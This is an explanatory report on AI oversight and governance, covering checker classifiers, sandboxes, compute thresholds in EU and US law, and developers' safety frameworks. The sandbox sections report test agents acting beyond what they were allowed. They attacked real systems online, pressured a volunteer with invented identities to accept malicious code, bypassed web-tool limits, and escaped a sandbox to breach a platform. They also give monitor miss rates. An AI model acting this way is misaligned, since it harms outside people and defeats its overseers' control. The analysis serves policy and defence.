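A checker model is too large to analyse completely, so its detection rate has to be measured instead, and the result varies with the test. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the tester trial and 7% of the synthetic attacks after strengthening. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic. A rule that relies on a checker would need to specify the kind of harm and the model version, and the detection rate would need measuring again after an update.

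If the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Some of the most troublesome sessions therefore end up with the weaker of the two checks. A user who has just seen several blocks may be more alert than the testers were, but the trial did not measure this.

### Sandboxes and internet access

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which software can run without reaching other systems. An agent with no connection to a server can't attack that server, whatever the agent is trying to do, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous action. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how easily people can run an AI system in a sandbox that lacks the relevant limit.

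In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tasked agents with breaking into simulated networks to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and the other was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

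The AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full abilities. Both choices were common practice in such tests.

The sandbox separated the agents from UK AISI's internal systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the people at risk were outside the sandbox, and the agents could reach them over the internet without any barrier. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

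The open connection also undid the separation between agents. The AISI had run them as independent tests, but one left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind. Separate runs are not isolated if they can all read and write on the same public website.

An error in the task instructions partly explains this behaviour. In a number of runs, it led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. However, some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. The AISI also says that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A sandbox that is adequate for one model can therefore be inadequate for a more capable one.

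The AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the actions had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general network monitoring because the tests had no live monitoring of their own. The AISI is now adding detailed network controls to these tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Staff must also justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

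### A sandbox that was closed only on paper

In Anthropic's own incidents, a configuration error left an internet connection open while its models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic counts four incidents, covering seven runs and four models, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. It believes none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

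The false statement about internet access may have made matters worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that it may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. That doesn't excuse the behaviour, since Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence that they were. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints, the model still took offensive actions, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. But the false statement does show a danger in relying on a safeguard that exists only in a document. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open.

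The errors also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own in July. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it found in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

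The three incidents in the first search involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Even if such runs had been spread evenly, a trial of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. Four of the six were in a single evaluation, so a small sample could have missed them even more easily. Watching how a system behaves is therefore a poor way to find out whether its sandbox is closed. Trying to open a connection from inside the sandbox would have revealed the error at once.

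Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, with a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision.
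- Confirm that the task has a solution, and state what is out of bounds.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

For its own high-risk tests, Anthropic moved to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in a replay of the earlier incidents. The cyber filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and auto mode would have blocked two. All of these results come from incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so they may overstate how well the monitors would work on new ones.

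### Limits on ordinary web use

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

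Some limits existed in this case, but they were weaker than isolation. A restriction in a web tool has to distinguish permitted requests from forbidden ones correctly every time, which is unnecessary in a sandbox with no internet connection. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose the cruder limit and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to KPRC AM 950's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026), the company is also improving its monitoring and plans to report more often on its models' behaviour.

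A fully isolated test can't show how an agent behaves on the internet, and the AISI wants its new controls to preserve as much realism as possible. Outside tests, many agents need the web to do their jobs. An agent that books travel has to submit forms on real websites, so its developer can't prevent a wrong submission by cutting off its internet access. Some narrower limits are still possible, such as letting an agent download code from a public site but not post there. Other limits would need a checker or a person to judge each action, with the weaknesses already described.

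A sandbox with no internet access comes closest of these separations to a reference monitor. If the only permitted connection is to the model, the rule is short enough for an engineer to check completely, and every attempt to connect to anything else has to be checked against it. The Anthropic incidents happened because nobody had confirmed that such a rule was in force. Resistance to tampering is harder to establish, because the software that enforces the sandbox is much larger than the rule. Fortune reported that in the July case at OpenAI, models exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated environment and breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checking the configuration would not have revealed that flaw. Having models attack the sandbox in advance may expose some flaws, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none remain, as Anderson's study warned about break-in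 tests.

### What cloud-only hosting excludes

Restricting where a model runs does not restrict what it can connect to. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US Department of War (the Defense Department) for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. One safeguard it lists is that the models run only in the cloud (in data centres) and not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a weapon.

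The argument is that a weapon making its own decisions in real time would need to carry the model on board. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that a weapon that depended on a distant data centre would stop working if someone cut the connection.

OpenAI's own answers show the limits of this reasoning. It cites cloud-only hosting as one reason the military can't use its models to power autonomous weapons, but leaves hosting out of its answer on mass surveillance. In both answers, it cites its safety software, the contract and existing rules. Surveillance consists largely of searching and summarising data, which is naturally done in a data centre.

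Even for weapons, the boundary is less clear than it sounds. Anthropic had dismissed a similar proposal in its own negotiations with the Pentagon, under which its models would synthesise intelligence before an operation but make no decisions to kill. Hvylya, citing a source who spoke to The Atlantic, reports that Anthropic considered the division between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". This account is second-hand, but the point can be checked against particular uses:

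| Use of the model | Does cloud-only hosting exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Running on board a weapon that has no connection | Yes, because the model is not on the device |
| Sending instructions to a weapon that stays connected | Not by itself, though delays or jamming may make it impractical |
| Analysing intelligence or proposing targets before an operation | No |
| Searching personal data for surveillance | No |
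| Deciding who receives a benefit or a security clearance | No |

For everything except the first use, OpenAI has to rely on its other safeguards. The contract allows "all lawful purposes". It forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the scope of this ban depends on those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, which would prevent later changes to them from loosening the contract. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* concluded that the published language did not appear to meaningfully restrict either domestic spying or fully autonomous weapons.

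On 2 March OpenAI announced extra wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement. According to a comment from the University of Oxford, the full contract is not public and the agreement does not prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners.

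Hosting helps OpenAI enforce these terms. Requests must go to models that run with OpenAI's safety software, and the company can update its classifiers or end the service. A customer with its own copy of a model could remove these controls. Cloud hosting therefore largely meets the reference monitor's requirements that every request pass through the check and that the user be unable to alter the check.

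It doesn't make the check itself verifiable. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of 500 people's travel records. The request may be lawful if they are foreign suspects and forbidden if they are Americans under general surveillance, but the wording could be identical. A classifier would need to know who the people are and why the analyst is asking. OpenAI says security-cleared staff will also be "in the loop", but it doesn't say what share of requests they will see.

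Hosting a model in the cloud also does not limit how its answers are used once they leave the data centre. If the model produces a list of targets, a weapon can use the list without a connection to it.

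## Training-compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule covers a model. It takes effect earlier than human reviewers, checker models and sandboxes, which act on a system that is already running. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American and international proposals for governing frontier AI (the most capable models) and identifies four measures for developers that recur across them. When the duties are this similar, a law's effect depends heavily on which models it covers.

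### Counting operations

Training passes data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations in this process, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. In the paper's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Real training takes longer because chips rarely run at full speed.

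A developer can also estimate the total before training begins. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

There is no standard method for counting training compute, though *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for one. Heim and Koessler consider the exact method unimportant because the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. A 20% error matters only for a model already close to the threshold.

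Which stages of training count toward the threshold matters more. After the main run, called pretraining, developers improve the model with further training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Heim and Koessler would exclude this further training, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much computation as pretraining. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, so that argument is weaker now. California's definition includes these later stages, and a recital to the AI Act suggests that they should count too.

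Lawmakers chose training compute largely because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a regulator can hear about a model before anyone has access to it. The figure is also easy to calculate and hard to dispute. According to Heim and Koessler, a company that rents out the chips could check it without learning the developer's secrets, and a high threshold spares small developers because compute costs money. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines ways around such thresholds, but attributes their use mainly to how easily they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

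### The European threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider then has extra duties, including testing the model and reducing its risks, unless it can show that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

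A model below the threshold is not presumed to be free of systemic risk. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* (2026), Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, regardless of compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may qualify. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

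Companies often modify models that others have trained. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that does this becomes a provider in its own right if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the company would become a provider only if its modification took more than 10^25.

Few modifications are likely to be that large. Apart from one small robotics model, fine-tuning took at most about 14% as much computation as pretraining in the cases Heim and Koessler knew of. They also cite research suggesting that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's capabilities as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without becoming responsible for it as a provider. The original provider keeps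 its duties, but may know nothing about the modified version.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out its three main definitions:

- A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can build on) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
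- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or started to, using that much computation itself.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Because a frontier developer must use the computation itself, a company that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model isn't one.

California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators replaced this power with an annual report recommending changes. The Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first report by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change the definition.

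The department must aim to recommend definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations meets all three aims better than a test of what a model can do. However, separate recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies. If legislators took "all" literally, fewer duties would depend on the threshold.

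New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It originally covered models above that threshold only if their computation cost at least $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from larger ones. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. This widened the law by removing the cost minimum, but also narrowed it by removing the provision on distilled models.

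### How capability rises without more training compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of capability that takes C operations now will take C/6^t after t years. If it takes 10^26 operations now, it will take less than both California's threshold and the EU's after about 15 months, and about 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two years.

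A developer can also use the gains to build better models without crossing the threshold. Suppose it uses 9 × 10^25 operations for each new model. After one year of sixfold gains, its latest model would be about as capable as a model trained with 5.4 × 10^26 operations using the old methods. California would not count any of these 9 × 10^25-operation models as a frontier model.

How quickly training becomes more efficient is uncertain. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the gain for developers catching up with existing models at 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that this figure relies on comparisons with models that used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. A lower rate would only delay the problem. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would fall below the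 EU threshold in a little over two years.

Distillation makes training compute a less reliable measure of capability, because a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations, generating its outputs took 10^24, and training the student on them took another 10^24. The AI Act's recital on counting compute includes the computation used to generate synthetic data but does not mention the teacher's training. If that training is not counted, the student's total is 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold, even though the student may have acquired much of what the teacher learned.

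A count of training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when people run it. A model can work on a problem for a minute or for days, and many copies can work on it together. Using more compute this way often lets a model solve harder problems, but it doesn't change the training count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* notes that the amount needed to make up for a given amount of training could vary by task, so lawmakers could not easily add this compute to the threshold.

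### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave evidence that this gap already affects leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

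According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that these totals include reinforcement learning. The models are therefore below California's threshold, even though the state's definition counts reinforcement learning.

Willison (2025), a software developer, reports that Anthropic told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

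Kaplan's statement does not place each model exactly, but the legal definitions give a result for each range:

| Operations used in training | AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 or fewer | Basic duties for general-purpose models; systemic-risk duties if the model's capabilities qualify, for example after designation by the Commission | Not a frontier model |
| More than 10^25, up to 10^26 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
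| More than 10^26 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Frontier model |

For a Claude model in the middle range, Anthropic would have the full systemic-risk duties in Europe, but California would treat the model as ordinary. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and a model in this range would not need one. Anthropic may still publish similar information voluntarily or to comply with other laws.

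However, some duties fall on the company, and one frontier model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, according to the National Law Review. Kaplan's statement covers "most" models released in 2026, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. If any model did, and the company's revenue is high enough, Anthropic is a large frontier developer.

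The company would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of its risk assessments, as described in the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the framework must apply to the company's frontier models, and the summaries concern internal use of those models, so neither duty extends to a smaller model just because the same company made it. A competitor would have no duties under SB 53 if it had never started a training run above 10^26 operations, even if its models were equally capable.

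Lowering the compute threshold would not close every gap in the law. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The reporting threshold concerns the kind of incident, so a lower compute threshold would not have made this one reportable.

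### The threshold as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and that any fixed threshold would become less useful as algorithms improved. They recommend a threshold only as an "initial filter" to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. It is meant to alert regulators to models that may cause large-scale harm and to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. Evaluations of each model should then determine what precautions it needs. On this view, it is a mistake to criticise a threshold for failing to constrain models, because that is not its purpose.

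A filter can also be useful without being precise. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing, and regulators can lift any temporary precautions afterwards. Better measures of risk are slower and more expensive, so they are impractical to use on every model. Heim and Koessler add that most AI regulation shouldn't depend on training compute. The AI Act's high-risk class, for example, depends on what a system is for.

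A compute threshold is also useful for the information it produces. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as aiming to generate evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better rules later. A threshold that covers only some of the leading models can still produce much of that evidence.

This defence works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. It is weaker where dangerous models fall below the threshold, because those models may never reach the evaluations that are supposed to provide the protection. In the formula for remaining harm, a threshold affects only c, the share of harmful cases that anyone examines. Suppose that 20 models could cause serious harm, 15 of them are above the threshold, and evaluations detect 80% of the dangerous models they cover. The evaluations would detect 12 of the 20. Perfect evaluations would detect 15 but still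 miss the five below the threshold.

The filter therefore has to stay well below the level at which models become dangerous, so someone has to keep adjusting it. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment by a legal research group on the state's draft policy report, supports thresholds as a way to keep rules proportionate but warns that numerical ones are particularly likely to become obsolete. Heim and Koessler say regulators might raise the threshold as well as lower it. They might raise it if the covered models turn out to be fairly safe, or if efficiency gains bring many small developers into scope who can't afford to comply.

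There is already a dispute in the United States about how low the threshold should be. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed 10^25 operations for a federal law. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold at that level was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken the first point, since some models that advanced the frontier had used less than a tenth of 10^27. The concern about smaller developers is reasonable, but Anthropic's proposal would exempt them because it covers only developers that also have high revenue or research spending.

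The filter defence also does not cover proposals that use compute as an actual limit. Some plans for slowing AI development internationally rely on monitoring the large computing clusters that frontier training needs. backslashN argues that Kaplan's figures are a problem for these plans, because a developer could train a dangerous model on a cluster that nobody monitors. In that case there is no second stage to correct the filter's mistakes.

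### Other triggers

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do and apply the rule if it can, for example, break into computer networks. The rule would then apply however the developer reached that capability, so better algorithms and distillation would not get around it. But a model can be tested only once it exists, and a capable model may fail because it had poor instructions or too little time. Tests also become outdated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as models improved. They work at METR, which specialises in such evaluations, so a regulator with less expertise would probably find it even harder to measure these capabilities.

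Effective compute is a measure that falls between plain compute and capability tests. It is the number of operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficiently the developer used them. If efficiency rose sixfold in a year, the developer that stayed at 9 × 10^25 operations would have an effective compute of 5.4 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain compute, but much harder to measure. The developer would also have a reason to underestimate its efficiency gains, and outsiders could not check the estimate from chip records.

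The other is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike an operation count, loss reflects gains from better algorithms. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but identified drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

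A rule could instead apply to every developer above a certain size. Revenue and spending are in company accounts, and a large company stays large even if better algorithms let it train models with less compute. Anthropic's proposal covers developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research and development spending. The largest companies are far above these amounts. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if only a tenth of that went to research, research spending would be about $4 billion a year.

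But both Anthropic's proposal and California's law add a size condition to the compute threshold instead of replacing it. Anthropic's proposal imposes duties only on developers that meet both conditions. California's law imposes some duties on every frontier developer and adds the most demanding ones for those with revenue above $500 million. Neither covers a developer whose models are all below the compute threshold. To cover a large company whose models use little training compute, a rule would have to make size sufficient by itself. Such a rule would still miss a small company that distils a dangerous model with little compute, and it would cover large companies whose models pose little risk.

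A regulator can deal with these unusual cases by designating models itself, as the AI Act allows. The Commission can weigh a model's benchmark results and number of users together, and it needs no new law when developers find a way to train with less compute. However, a provider that trains a model with fewer than 10^25 operations has no duty to notify the Commission just because the model is unusually capable. The Commission has to find out another way, perhaps from the scientific panel or published test results, and by then the model may already be in use. If the provider has published the model's parameters, designating it later can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

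## Release tiers and restricted access

A compute threshold can bring a model to a regulator's attention, but someone still has to decide how to protect the model and who may use it. The leading developers make these decisions under frameworks they write themselves. They test what a model can do and assign it a level based on the results. That level determines how well they guard the model's weights (its parameters), which requests they filter and which release tiers they offer. A release tier sets who may use a model and under what conditions. For example, a company might give the public a version that refuses to write attack code, and give vetted security researchers one that will write it.

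Companies began voluntarily publishing frontier AI safety policies in September 2023. By December 2025, twenty companies had agreed to publish one and twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### What the levels trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025, tracks a small number of dangerous abilities, including biological, chemical and cyber ones. Each has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical model could open new ones. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that High models need safeguards before OpenAI deploys them, and Critical models also need them during development.

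For cyberattacks, a model is at High if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist complex and stealthy intrusions (OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*). It is at Critical if it can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The two definitions differ mainly in degree, so evaluators have to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much human involvement counts as help.

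Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It recommends a security level for each, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. A model that greatly assists cyberattacks calls for level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. A model that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities calls for level 4. Before releasing a model at a critical level, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

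Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for the automation of research. None specifically covers cyberattacks. For a model that could help someone with basic technical training make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, Anthropic promises filters, tests of those filters, security controls, and access rules that exempt trusted users from some filtering. It also lists stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting alone.

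| Developer | Levels | What a level changes | How competitors affect the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development too at Critical | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels, and lower "tracked" levels for some risks | Security, safeguards against misuse and, at critical levels, a safety case | Weaker safeguards on a comparable public model can make a release more acceptable |
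| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | Anthropic's own safeguards, plus recommendations for the industry | Anthropic follows the recommendations unconditionally only if others do, or if it has a clear lead |

The last column matters because a level does not fix the safeguards as firmly as the word "threshold" implies. Companies have a sensible argument for considering competitors, since filtering a model prevents little harm if attackers can already use an equally capable one without filters. But the argument can become circular. Suppose companies A and B release equally capable models with weak filters. A can say that better filters would only drive attackers to B, and B can say the same about A. Both are right, and neither improves its filters, although the public would be safer if both did. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of its measures reduce risk for society only if all relevant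 organisations adopt similar ones.

### OpenAI's Astra moves up a level

In early August 2026, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra and could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced this on 7 August and treated the model as potentially Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

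These measures were more than a formality, since they delayed OpenAI's own best model and raised its computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold, and so were many of Astra's workloads. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

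The Critical level was only partly responsible for the slowdown, which OpenAI attributed to both Astra's test results and the Hugging Face breach in July. The breach alone might have led to much of the work. It also exposed a gap in the framework, which requires safeguards during development only for models at Critical. Astra was the first model at that level and had no part in the breach, so the requirement did not apply to the models involved, yet they did harm before release. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

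### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, receive the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the decision depends heavily on comparisons with competitors. The officer also carries out the policy, decides how to interpret it and works with the chief executive to propose changes. Those changes need approval from the board, which must first consult the trust.

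Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it, and requires a review of the framework at least once a year. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical based on its own evaluations and expert assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which does this work, in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

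A developer is well placed to set the level because it knows the model best and can test it before anyone else has access, but it loses money if the level is too high. The definitions also leave it a lot of discretion. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. An honest developer and a careless one could therefore run different tests on the same model and reach different levels while both following their frameworks. Several outside organisations now assess some models, but under these frameworks the developer makes the final decision.

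### The pause that Anthropic gave up

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made a firm promise to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with the current division between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for everyone.

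Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept a narrower promise to delay as needed until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

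This argument does not address one advantage of the old promise. Outsiders could, at least in principle, tell whether Anthropic had kept it by checking whether the company held a model back until its safeguards were in place. The new promise depends on what Anthropic believes about its competitors' unreleased models, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to apply it. But a company that would abandon a promise under pressure gives people false assurance by making it. Version 3.0 also added public risk reports every three to six months.

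Anthropic also now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the target and judged the result itself, so this is better evidence of effort than of how safe the filters are.

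A weaker written commitment does not always mean weaker conduct. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he wants in legislation. But because the pause is voluntary, the company can end it whenever it chooses.

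Version 3.4 was the fifth version of the policy in less than five months. Frequent revision can be reasonable because the models are changing quickly, and some revisions make a framework stricter. Google DeepMind's latest revision added the lower tracked levels and raised its security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But anyone relying on a framework has to check which version was in force when the developer made a decision.

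### When the law requires a framework

GovAI describes these documents as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. This is a management rule, so each company largely decides what its framework contains.

A duty on developers to follow their own frameworks works well against a company that ignores its plan. If a framework promises two weeks of testing before each release and the developer tests for two days, a regulator can hold it to the written standard. The duty is much weaker if the developer first shortens the promise to two days and then keeps it. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove specific numbers from the framework, because a vague promise is harder to break.

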